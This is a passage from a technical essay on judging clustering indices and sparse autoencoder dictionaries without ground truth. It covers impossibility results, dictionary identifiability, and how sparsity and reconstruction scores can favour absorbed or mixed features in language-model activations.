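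A more refined test is to score every candidate partition with both an internal and an external index and measure how well the scores correlate. In one example from Simpson and colleagues, the silhouette and Dunn indices both rank the planted partition first, but across all the candidates, the silhouette's correlation with the Jaccard index is 0.77 and Dunn's is 0.04. Without the planted partition, the candidate ranked first by the silhouette would have had a Jaccard score near 0.9, and the one ranked first by Dunn would have had a score below 0.6. This case is more relevant to dictionaries, since nobody expects a perfect one to be among the candidates.

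Correlation can mislead too. Simpson and colleagues found that an older index, Ratkowsky–Lance, reached a correlation of 0.93 on one data set even though it mostly tracked the number of clusters and kept moving in the same direction past the correct number. A dictionary score that only tracked L0 could also pass a correlation test if quality and L0 happened to be correlated across the dictionaries tested.

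Simpson and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, with 26 indices, eight clustering algorithms and 16,177 artificial data sets. They accept that planting clusters means deciding in advance what a cluster is. They argue that drawing clusters from known probability distributions fits the statistical idea behind most indices, and that anyone who uses an index has already accepted the definition of a cluster built into it. This is reasonable, but it means that an index that does well has only been shown to be good at finding the kind of clusters the experimenters planted. Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, describes a common way to generate artificial data, which is to choose *k* centres and scatter points around each according to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Such data suit indices that give compact clusters high scores.

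Even complete knowledge of how the data arose may not determine the right partition. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives an example that combines five Gaussian distributions, two of them with the same centre. The resulting density has five components but only four peaks. With a suitable cut-off, it has three separate regions of high density. The best *k*-means partition into five clusters differs from all of these groupings. A researcher could defend any of them as the true clustering, depending on whether clusters are supposed to be sources, peaks, dense regions or groups that a central point represents well.

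### Optimising the indices directly

Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022), in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, used a harsher test than picking the best-scoring of a few sensible candidates. They searched for the partition with the highest possible value of each index and compared that partition with expert labels. They tested 52 indices on 62 data sets, always with the same number of clusters as the experts had used.

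The search started from about 100 partitions per data set, many of them duplicates, and moved one point at a time to a different cluster. The starting partitions included the experts' partition, so whenever the search ended at a different partition, that partition had a higher index value than the experts' one. For the 13 data sets with several expert partitions, only the closest match to any of them counted.

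| Index | Mean ARI | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies–Bouldin | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Silhouette | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Caliński–Harabasz | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Dunn | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Share of 25 nearest neighbours in the same cluster | 0.71 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Performance varied more than the averages show. The Dunn index matched the experts perfectly on at least a quarter of the data sets and did little better than chance on another quarter. Davies–Bouldin tended to favour partitions with a few huge clusters and several tiny ones. The best result, a mean ARI of 0.78, came from Genie, a clustering algorithm that the same group had developed earlier and that doesn't maximise any of these indices.

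The indices that did best use only near neighbours. When Gagolewski and colleagues replaced the compactness part of some of these indices with a constant, the results got no worse. I would not conclude that compactness is irrelevant to clustering.

The collection includes rings, spirals, zigzags and a smile. In these shapes, neighbouring points form chains, and the ends of a cluster can be far apart. The ranking might well be different on rounder data.

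Optimising an index also produces absurd partitions that no ordinary algorithm would propose, so an index can fail this test and still rank ordinary partitions sensibly. Gagolewski and colleagues allow for this, concluding only that several popular indices make poor objectives, while some may still help to choose the number of clusters. The harsher test of optimisation is the relevant one for reconstruction and sparsity, because SAE training optimises both directly.

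### Why labels are not a neutral referee

All of this assumes that the expert labels are right. On one of the 62 data sets, a collection of sonar readings, no method achieved an ARI above 0.036. Gagolewski and colleagues call such data inherently hard to cluster. Alternatively, the labels may mark a distinction that doesn't form clusters in these measurements, in which case a low score doesn't show that the method clustered the data badly.

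The assumption that classes are clusters is still common. Todeschini (2024) uses "correct partition" to mean the true data classes. *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (2026) assumes by default that classes capture all meaningful structure, so any finer division is unnecessary complexity.

Färber, Günnemann and colleagues (2010), in *On Using Class-Labels in Evaluation of Clusterings*, show that class labels can be a poor standard for judging clusterings. They examined a well-known data set of handwritten digits, which records eight pen positions for each digit. The labels give ten classes, but the researchers found almost 30 meaningful groups, because people write the same digit in different ways. Some writers start a 9 in the top right corner and others start lower down, so the 9s split into two groups. A 3 and a 9 can also end in the same curve, so a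 method that looks at the last few pen positions will merge them. Both the split and the merger count as errors when scored against the ten labels.

Their other example is a collection of photographs of 1,000 objects, in which each object is its own class. They clustered the photographs by colour. One cluster contained the front views of three similar packets of baking mix, and another contained the side and back views of the same packets. This grouping is sensible and easy to describe, but it doesn't match the labels, which put each packet in a separate class.

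Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2022), in *Sanity Check for External Clustering Validation Benchmarks using Internal Validation Measures*, point out that a low external score may therefore be due to either a bad clustering or labels that don't match the clusters. They propose checking the labels first, by treating the classes as a partition and scoring it with an internal index. Scores from ordinary internal indices can't be compared across data sets, so Jeon and colleagues add four axioms to Ackerman and Ben-David's. The score should not depend on the number of points, dimensions or classes, and it should always range from 0 to 1.

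They used an index adapted along these lines to rank 96 labelled data sets. Nobody has a ground truth for how well labels match clusters, so they checked the ranking against the average external score of nine clustering algorithms, which they admit is probably biased towards the kinds of cluster those algorithms can find. *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets* (2025) extends the method to six indices and suggests using it to filter benchmarks. Filtering makes sense for comparing clustering algorithms, but it would be circular for comparing internal indices, because it would first remove the data sets on which the filtering index disagrees with the labels.

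### External indices disagree too

Even when everyone accepts a reference partition, somebody has to decide how to measure closeness to it. Suppose ten news articles cover five events, with two articles per event. One algorithm leaves every article on its own. Another keeps each matching pair together but merges some events, giving groups of four, four and two. Of the 45 possible pairs of articles, the first algorithm classifies 40 correctly and the second 37, so their Rand scores are 0.89 and 0.82. But the first never puts two matching articles together, so its Jaccard score is 0, compared with 0.38 for the second. The first algorithm's Rand score is high because it keeps unrelated articles apart, which is easy when most pairs are unrelated.

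In *Systematic Analysis of Cluster Similarity Indices*, Gösgens, Tikhonov and Prokhorenkova (2021) report that such conflicts are frequent in practice. They ran eight clustering algorithms on 16 real data sets and used external indices to compare the algorithms in pairs. ARI and variation of information, another popular index, disagreed about which algorithm was better in 37.6 percent of cases. The two indices that agreed most often, among the pairs reported, still disagreed in 3.6 percent of cases.

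Gösgens and colleagues also compared the indices with user preferences at a large news aggregator, which was choosing between two algorithms for grouping articles into events. The first algorithm scored higher on three of nine indices, including Rand (0.9915 against 0.9901), and the second scored higher on the other six, including ARI (0.62 against 0.60). An online experiment then showed that users preferred the second algorithm. This is good evidence about news aggregation, but it is a single comparison, and Gösgens and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are expensive and don't generalise to other applications.

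Their alternative is to list desirable properties and prove which indices have them. The one they consider most important is a constant baseline, meaning that an index should not favour a partition just because its clusters are large or small. Another is that dissimilarity should behave like a distance. Then, if the experts' partition is within ε of the true partition, a candidate's distances to the two differ by at most ε. This is one of the few precise statements about imperfect labels, but it requires a value for ε, which nobody can measure without the true partition.

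### Does quality depend on purpose?

The aggregator could settle its dispute because it knew what its clusters were for. Ben-David (2018), in *Clustering*, argues that the choice of method should always start there. The usual definition says that similar points belong together and dissimilar points belong apart. Points spaced closely along a long line can't satisfy both halves. If every point shares a cluster with its neighbours, the two ends of the line share one too, however far apart they are. Any method has to sacrifice something, and different tasks can afford different sacrifices:

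- A hospital that merges duplicate patient records must not put two different people together.
- Someone predicting the spread of a plant fungus needs neighbouring plants to share a cluster, however long the chain becomes.
- A city drawing school districts needs clusters of similar size.

Ben-David complains that practitioners ignore all this and pick whatever their field or software offers. Theorists look for faster ways to minimise objectives that users may have no reason to care about. He wants each algorithm to come with a profile of its properties, so users could match it to their task.

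Ben-David himself raises the main difficulty with such profiles. Formal properties describe what an algorithm does across all possible data sets, but a user has only one. An algorithm that violates a property on some data sets may still satisfy it on the user's, as *k*-means satisfies consistency when clusters are far enough apart. He also suggests that an expert could cluster a small sample by hand to guide the algorithm. That works for patient records, but it requires an expert who can recognise the right clustering.

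Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, apply similar reasoning to evaluation. They argue that how good a clustering is depends on why the user wants it and what the user will do with it. A procedure that is independent of the application therefore cannot establish which clustering algorithm is better, and each type of use needs its own form of evaluation. They propose a taxonomy of clustering problems so that similar uses can share a form of evaluation.

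This argument is convincing for what Hennig calls constructive aims, where people divide up data for convenience. A company can profit from dividing its customers into segments whether or not the customers form natural groups. The argument is less helpful for realist aims, where people want to discover groups that exist. A biologist who wants to know whether two populations are separate species learns little from hearing that it is useful to treat them as such. Even if discovery counts as a use, as von Luxburg and colleagues could reply, the biologist can't directly observe whether a discovery is correct in the way a news aggregator can observe whether its readers are happier, so the problem of validating without ground truth remains. Interpretability researchers have both constructive aims, such as removing gender from a classifier, and realist ones, such as finding the directions that a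 model actually uses.

Hennig agrees that there is no single true clustering, but thinks researchers can still test for the kind they want. They can't tell from the data alone which groups are real, because the same objects can usually be divided into real categories in many ways. They must therefore say what characteristics their clusters should have. Hennig lists thirteen, including small distances within clusters, good representation by a central point, high density, stability and roughly equal sizes. Some of these conflict. For example, a dense region can be long and thin, with large distances between some of its points. Once researchers have chosen the characteristics they want, they can check most of them against the data, and others can criticise the choice.

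This also accommodates realist aims. A biologist can work out what pattern of genetic similarity interbreeding should produce, then look for it. Since a species may be widespread and vary a great deal, the biologist would have good reason to avoid *k*-means, which penalises large distances within clusters.

Researchers often don't know what they need from a clustering until they see the results. Hennig reports from his advisory work that they may realise small clusters are useless to them only after a method has produced some. If they can revise their requirements whenever the results disappoint them, the requirements no longer test anything. Hennig's safeguard is to confirm the revised analysis on new data. This protects against requirements that fit the accidents of one sample. It doesn't protect against a mistaken theory of how species differ genetically, because that theory would lead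 to the same wrong clusters in the new data. To catch that mistake, biologists need other evidence, such as records of which animals interbreed.

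## Do the impossibility results carry over to dictionaries?

Kleinberg's theorem does not directly apply to dictionaries. A clustering function takes a table of distances and returns a partition, whereas an SAE takes vectors and returns directions, and each activation is represented by a combination of several directions. The consistency axiom therefore has no obvious meaning for an SAE. Two activations may share three latents and differ in forty, so it is unclear whether the axiom should allow the distance between them to shrink or grow.

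Scale-invariance carries over to dictionaries, but some SAEs lack it. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the squared reconstruction error by 100 but the penalty on the latents' total strength by only 10. If the penalty's weight λ stays fixed, accuracy then counts for more relative to sparsity, and training may produce different latents. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, and its best dictionary is the same at any scale.

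Roddenberry, Zhu and Segarra (2021) needed new axioms to prove a similar theorem for another kind of output. *An Impossibility Theorem for Node Embedding* covers methods that give each point in a network a position instead of a group. Leaving aside optional labels on the points, they propose three axioms. When there are only two points, the distance between their new positions should depend only on their original distance. Mapping one network into another without increasing any original distance should not increase any new distance either. And for every pair of points, it should be possible to change their new distance by stretching the other distances. The first two axioms conflict with the third because they force the closest pair to sit exactly as far apart as it would on its own, however far away the other points are. An impossibility theorem for dictionaries would likewise need its own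 axioms, and an argument that a good method should satisfy them.

The impossibility results carry over only by analogy. Whatever the data, the *k*-means loss favours finer partitions, and reconstruction error likewise favours wider dictionaries and higher L0. A wider dictionary can contain every direction of a narrower one and leave the extra latents inactive, so the lowest achievable error never rises with width. Similarly, a limit of 41 active latents permits every reconstruction that a limit of 40 does. A bad training run can still produce a larger error at a greater width or higher L0.

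Adding a sparsity penalty removes the preference for higher L0 but not for greater width. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the activation (3, 4) from latents along the two axes, with strengths 3 and 4, which total 7. With an extra latent pointing at (3, 4), it needs only that latent, at strength 5. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, uses this argument to show that extra latents keep lowering the training loss until each data point has its own. Points on the same ray from the SAE's bias vector can share a latent, and points very close to the bias need none. By then the dictionary has memorised its data, with excellent scores for both sparsity and reconstruction. Dorrell's proof assumes that the optimiser can choose the latents' strengths freely, so a real SAE, with its simple encoder, may not reach full memorisation.

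### One set of activations, two dictionaries

Even at a fixed width, different dictionaries can explain the same activations equally well. This is the problem of identifiability. Put the activations side by side as the columns of a matrix *X*, the dictionary's directions in *D*, and the weights in *C*. For any invertible matrix *M*,

$$X = DC = (DM)(M^{-1}C)$$

so *DM* is another dictionary with exactly the same reconstruction. If *M* only reorders or rescales the directions, the change is harmless, but most choices of *M* mix them.

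Two dimensions are enough for an example. Dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and dictionary B has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both rebuild these three activations perfectly, with no negative weights:

| Activation | Weights in A | Weights in B |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| (3, 4) | 0 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| (8, 4) | 5 and 5 | 8 and 4 |
| L0 | 1.33 | 1.67 |

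Explained variance is 1 for both, so reconstruction can't choose between them. Sparsity can, and it chooses A.

Whether A is the right choice depends on the network. Suppose the network's real features are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "labrador". Since every labrador is a dog, the labrador feature never fires without the dog feature, which matches the pattern of weights in B. Dictionary A is sparser only because its second latent represents labradors by itself while the dog latent does not fire, which is a case of feature absorption.

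Dorrell proves that, in general, a dictionary is never optimal if one latent fires only when another does, unless the two point in the same direction. In an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2 small, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents on text like the training data and found none that violated a broader condition from which this result follows. Language has many nested categories, so the absence of nested latents reflects the training objective and isn't evidence about how the model stores those categories.

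### When sparsity singles out one dictionary

Sparsity does give the right answer under certain conditions, which mathematicians worked out long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. A clear version comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Let the true dictionary have *m* directions, and suppose that:

1. Every activation is an exact weighted sum of at most *k* of them.
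2. No activation can be written in two different ways as a sum of at most *k* true directions. Equivalently, no 2*k* of the directions are linearly dependent.
3. The data include *k* + 1 activations, with randomly drawn weights, for every possible set of *k* directions.

Then, with probability one, any dictionary of *m* directions that reconstructs all the data exactly, using at most *k* at a time, is the true dictionary up to order and scale, and its weights are also correct. This holds whichever algorithm found the dictionary. In this setting, perfect reconstruction at the right L0 is a fully valid score.

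The proof is short when *k* = 1. Each activation is a multiple of one true direction, and the learned dictionary must also reconstruct it from one direction, so the two directions are parallel. Two true directions can't share a learned one, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the second condition forbids. So the *m* true directions match the *m* learned ones, one to one. For larger *k*, the same idea applies to the subspaces that sets of *k* directions span, but extracting the individual directions takes more work.

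*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) proved an earlier version. According to Hillar and Sommer, that version also required the learned dictionary to satisfy the second condition and placed requirements on the learned weights. Dropping those requirements matters for validation because researchers want to infer that a learned dictionary is good without assuming it.

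The third condition is impossible to meet at the scale of an SAE. With 4,096 directions and 40 active at a time, it requires about 10<sup>98</sup> activations. This many samples are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) proved a weaker result that needs only about a constant times *m* log *m* samples, for dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions. Their criterion is the total size of the weights, which the standard SAE also penalises. They assume that each weight is non-zero with probability *p*, independently of the others, and otherwise Gaussian. If the directions are also close enough to right angles, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum, meaning that every slightly different dictionary gives a larger total.

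In two dimensions with plenty of data, their condition is that the cosine between the two directions is less than 1 − *p*. The directions in dictionary A have a cosine of 0.6, so they meet it only if each is active on fewer than 40 percent of inputs. Features that fire more often must have directions closer to right angles. The condition guarantees only a local minimum, so a wrong dictionary elsewhere might have an even lower objective value. Gribonval and Schnass found no such dictionary in their two-dimensional experiments, and they left the case of more directions than dimensions open. *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) later proved local results for that case with a different criterion.

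Activations in language models may violate nearly all of these conditions:

- They are unlikely to be exact sparse sums. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) shows that uniqueness survives approximately if the noise is small, but SAEs usually leave a substantial error, and nobody knows how much of it is noise and how much is missing features.
- Features don't occur in every combination. Some never meet, and others, like "labrador", never appear without a companion.
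- Related features may have similar directions, which makes linear dependence more likely. Checking the second condition directly is also infeasible for a large dictionary, since *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that the computation is NP-hard.
- Nobody knows *m*, the number of true features, or whether one value of *k* suits every token.

Some features may not be sparse at all. Dorrell shows that the best SAE gives a single quantity that varies along one line one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise two latents pointing in opposite directions. Other researchers have found such opposite pairs in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2. Counting each latent as a feature would count these quantities twice.

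### Learning without assumptions

The uniqueness theorems start from strong assumptions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves an impossibility result for disentanglement without such assumptions. Disentanglement is the attempt to train a network, usually on images, so that each number in its internal code tracks one factor behind the image, such as an object's colour or position. Suppose independent factors *z* generate the images. The paper proves that, if there are at least two factors, infinitely many functions *f* scramble them so that every new variable depends on every old one, while *f*(*z*) has exactly the same probability distribution as *z*. A process that starts from *f*(*z*), unscrambles it and then generates the image produces the same images equally often, so no method that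 uses only the images can determine which set of factors is the real one.

The simplest case has two independent factors with the same Gaussian distribution. Their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, even though each new axis mixes both factors. If the factors are uniform, the plot is a square and the rotation would be visible, but the theorem guarantees that some more complicated transformation mixes the factors and leaves the square unchanged.

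This doesn't contradict Hillar and Sommer, who allow only weighted sums of directions and require most weights to be zero. These restrictions give the data a recognizable geometric structure. For instance, when only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on rays from the origin, and a rotated dictionary would need more latents to reconstruct them. Locatello and colleagues allow any function to turn factors into images, so they can't rely on such structure. They don't rule out disentanglement in practice, but conclude that success depends on assumptions about both the model and the data, which researchers should state.

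### Choosing good models without labels

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether unsupervised scores can pick out good models in practice. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. They used six training methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They then compared unsupervised scores, including reconstruction error and the training objective, with six measures of disentanglement that use the known factors. They found some correlations but no clear pattern across measures and data sets, and concluded that selecting models this way was unlikely to work.

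The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent, so runs with bad settings and a lucky seed often beat less lucky runs with good settings.

They also tested whether settings chosen on a data set with known factors could be reused elsewhere. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 percent of trials when only the seed changed. The figure fell to 59.3 percent on a different data set, and to 54.9 percent, little better than chance, when the disentanglement measure changed as well. SAE settings tuned on artificial data may therefore not suit a language model.

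Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, replied with a score that needs no labels and does much better. Their unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR) is based on the idea that disentangled models resemble one another more than entangled models do, because a model can be entangled in many ways. They train the same model with several seeds and, for each pair of resulting codes, measure how strongly every variable in one is related to every variable in the other. A pair scores highly if each variable is strongly related to just one variable in the other code, regardless of order or sign. A model's UDR is the median score over its pairs.

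Duan and colleagues evaluated 5,400 trained models, some of them from the earlier experiment. UDR's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four measures that use the known factors, or 0.60 for comparisons of models across different settings. The four measures' average correlation with one another was not much higher, at 0.67. This is strong evidence that an unsupervised score can be useful for a particular family of models.

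UDR is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it relies on how these autoencoders are built. Earlier work had shown that details of their design push them towards the same solution on every run, one that separates factors by how much each changes the image. Agreement between runs shows whether a model reached that solution, but not whether the solution is the right one.

Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance that are at right angles to each other, and it normally returns the same directions every time. It would therefore score perfectly for agreement, but it could never find both directions of dictionary A, which aren't at right angles. Similarly, agreement across seeds shows that an SAE is reliable, but doesn't show that its features are correct.

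UDR also doesn't penalise a model for missing some of the factors, as Duan and colleagues point out. In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) used UDR as the target for tuning their models, which then consistently learned the few factors that change the image most and ignored the rest. In one case UDR was 0.899, while a measure based on the known factors was only 0.198 out of a maximum of 1. As with the clustering indices, a score that ranks ordinary candidates reasonably well can fail once someone optimises it.

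### When sparse autoencoders recover features

In more recent theory that deals with SAEs directly, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*) study a simplified SAE that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding and has no sparsity penalty. They assume that features fire independently and that activations are sums of feature directions. This SAE has a unique best solution, which recovers the features, if it has exactly as many latents as there are features, the features are so sparse that almost no input has more than one, and no two feature directions have a positive cosine.

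When several features fire together, even the correct dictionary can give the wrong strengths. In one of their examples, the first feature has a direction to itself, while the second and third point in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the opposing features nearly cancel, and the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive. The reconstruction is still perfect because both sets of strengths produce the same activation. No encoder could distinguish the two sets from that activation alone, and a preference for sparsity would favor the wrong one.

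Cui and colleagues also state that the true directions minimise reconstruction error when they form larger polygons, even if features often fire together. This can't be right in general, because if three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, the true dictionary leaves an error whenever two fire at once, while four latents pointing up, down, left and right reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly.

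Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this freedom extends to all the main SAE designs. For very sparse features, they prove that a simplified form of the loss is zero if and only if each true direction, fed in alone, comes out unchanged. The latents can achieve this together even if none of them matches a feature. On artificial data with four features, they obtained a loss of almost zero with no latent aligned to any of the four. Their remedy, feature anchoring, improves recovery by fixing some latents to directions the researcher already knows, so it requires part of the ground truth.

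Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a more modest goal. They ask only that two SAEs trained separately on the same data end up with nearly the same dictionary and weights. Agreement doesn't make the result true, but if two runs disagree, they can't both be right. Nelson and colleagues prove that the runs will nearly agree under these conditions:

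- reconstruction error is low;
- latents that are active on any two observed inputs have directions close to right angles;
- latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, with sufficiently varied weights.

The second condition covers only combinations that occur, so researchers can estimate it for a trained SAE, unlike the classical version. The third still excludes nested features such as "dog" and "labrador". Nelson and colleagues also prove that agreement on the dictionary alone isn't enough, because with some dictionaries two encoders can activate different latents and reconstruct the data equally well.

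They then built an SAE to suit the theory, with negative weights allowed, a penalty that pushes co-occurring latents towards right angles, and an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the dictionaries from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 after matching, compared with 0.606 for an ordinary TopK SAE. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the order reversed:

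| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| TopK with negative weights | 0.177 | 0.873 |
| Full design with multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 |

The design with the lowest error had the least repeatable dictionary. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising the more complex encoder. They may be right, but the same encoder trained well on artificial data of the same size, so it is at least as plausible that real activations violate the theorem's assumptions.

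The argument behind Locatello's theorem applies to scores as well as to training methods. A score that depends only on the activations and the dictionary, as L0 and explained variance do, ranks candidate dictionaries the same way whichever features produced the activations. If two different sets of features could have produced them, the score can't be right in both cases. In the two-dimensional example, L0 ranks dictionary A higher whether the network's features are A's directions or "dog" and "labrador". L0 is therefore valid for this choice only if something rules out the second possibility, such as an assumption that every feature sometimes fires alone. The three activations fit both accounts perfectly, so they can't test that assumption, but an experiment on the network might. If "dog" is a separate feature, removing the (1, 0) component from a labrador's activation should stop the network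 from treating the labrador as a dog without affecting what else it has stored about labradors.

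## Sparsity and reconstruction scores

L0 and explained variance remain the standard way to compare SAEs, even though both can favour the wrong dictionary. Researchers train each design at several sparsity levels, plot a measure of reconstruction against L0, and prefer the design with the higher curve. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses this comparison to support a new training method. It reports better explained variance and recovered loss at all four sparsity levels it tried, for three dictionary sizes and two language models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) plots such curves for SAEs trained on the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

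The two measures of reconstruction, explained variance and recovered loss, can give conflicting results. Explained variance depends on squared error, and *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error allocates an SAE's capacity by distance in activation space. Leaving out a feature that adds little length to the activation increases this error only slightly, even if the model relies on that feature to choose the next word. Recovered loss reflects that kind of damage, so many papers plot both.

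The curve is meant to show that a dictionary has found the right features, not only that it compresses well. The argument is that if activations are sums of a few features, a dictionary that rebuilds them from a few latents must have found those features. An SAE wide enough to memorise its data is a counterexample, as Karvonen and colleagues also point out. The same problem can arise with only two latents, so replying that nobody trains an SAE that wide would not save the argument.

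### A perfect score for the wrong dictionary

The "dog" and "labrador" example showed that L0 can favour an absorbing dictionary, and a similar example with firing rates shows how much of a concept such a dictionary can miss. Suppose a network has two features at right angles, $e_1$ for "animal" and $e_2$ for "dog". Half of its inputs contain no animal and have an activation of zero. Another 30 percent contain an animal other than a dog, with activation $e_1$, and the remaining 20 percent contain a dog, with activation $e_1 + e_2$. The true dictionary is $\{e_1, e_2\}$. The rival dictionary is $\{e_1, (e_1+e_2)/\sqrt{2}\}$, whose second latent represents "animal" and "dog" together.

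| Input | Share | Latents active in the true dictionary | Latents active in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 50% | none | none |
| Other animal | 30% | "animal" | "animal" |
| Dog | 20% | "animal" and "dog" | "dog" |
| **L0** | | **0.7** | **0.5** |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so explained variance and recovered loss are 1 for both. The rival is sparser, but its "animal" latent misses every dog and so fires on only 60 percent of animals. This is feature absorption, and an ordinary SAE can learn it. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activation's two coordinates, the encoder only needs to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ for the first latent and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\,x_2)$ for the second. The standard penalty on total strength is also lower for the rival, at 0.58 compared with 0.7 for the other dictionary.

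The gap looks even larger on a plot at equal L0. To reach an L0 of 0.5, the true dictionary has to leave out one latent for every dog, or make equivalent cuts elsewhere, and its explained variance falls to 0.51, compared with 1 for the rival.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced the same fault in *A is for Absorption* by training an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could fire only if a more general one did, the general feature's latent stopped firing when both were present, and the specific feature's latent took on the general feature's direction. The other two features were unaffected.

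They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. The "short" example, in which a latent for "short" fires in place of the main "starts with S" latent, comes from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount in that direction.

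Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. This test is much like the one proposed above for "dog" and "labrador", and its result is evidence for a separate "starts with S" feature that the model also uses for "short". It doesn't show whether removing that component would leave all the model's other information about "short" intact.

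### Too few latents

Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. Narrowing the SAE to counter absorption leaves less room for specialised latents but creates a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents for its features mixes correlated features together, because a mixture reconstructs better than a clean latent.

In the animal example, suppose the SAE has only one latent and no bias. A latent along $e_1$ reconstructs animals other than dogs perfectly but misses the dog component, for an average squared error of 0.2. A latent along $2e_1 + e_2$ reconstructs every animal slightly wrong, but its average squared error is 0.1. Both latents fire on the same inputs, so L0 is 0.5 for each, but explained variance is 0.51 for the first and 0.76 for the second. The latent that is part "animal" and part "dog" therefore scores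 better on the curve.

In their own single-latent experiments, Chanin and colleagues used two features and changed only how often they fired together:

- When the features were independent, the latent matched the first feature. The SAE's bias, which it adds to every reconstruction, took on the average amount of the second.
- When the second feature fired only with the first, the latent mixed in some of the second, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't help.
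- When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent mixed in a *negative* amount of the second. Again, a stronger penalty didn't help.
- When the features were positively correlated but could fire separately, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing.

To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the enlarged and the original version. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one. The old latents shifted more along the new latents than along random directions at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and shifted most in the narrow SAEs. In one case, adding a latent for style sheets in web pages removed the most from an old latent for "rel", the HTML attribute used in linking to them.

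However, random directions are a weak control. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any chance differences between the two training runs probably lie mostly along those high-variance directions. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from chance differences rather than hedging. The much larger effect in narrow SAEs is more convincing because the theory predicts it.

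Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse.

### Too few latents at a time

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to use enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 orthogonal features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all the features, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. When they also limited the correct dictionary to an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the mixed one. At every L0 they tested below 11, a researcher relying on the sparsity-reconstruction curve would reject the correct dictionary.

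They also prove that training moves away from the correct dictionary in this situation. Suppose that feature *j* is present on some inputs but its latent isn't among those selected to fire, while latent *i* is. Tilting latent *i* by a small amount ε towards feature *j* reduces the squared error on those inputs by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, the error rises by at most an amount proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the decrease is larger than the increase, so the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

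The proof assumes that the features are at right angles and that the SAE has no bias and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. It predicts mixing whenever features occur together, including by chance, but in an experiment with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found none when the features were uncorrelated. This is likely because the bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, as in the single-latent experiment, so the latents pick up only the correlated part. This would also explain why latents pick up negative amounts of features that are negatively correlated with their own, which the proof doesn't predict.

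Setting L0 too high also produced some mixed latents, but many remained correct. Starting too low was harder to correct than starting too high. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

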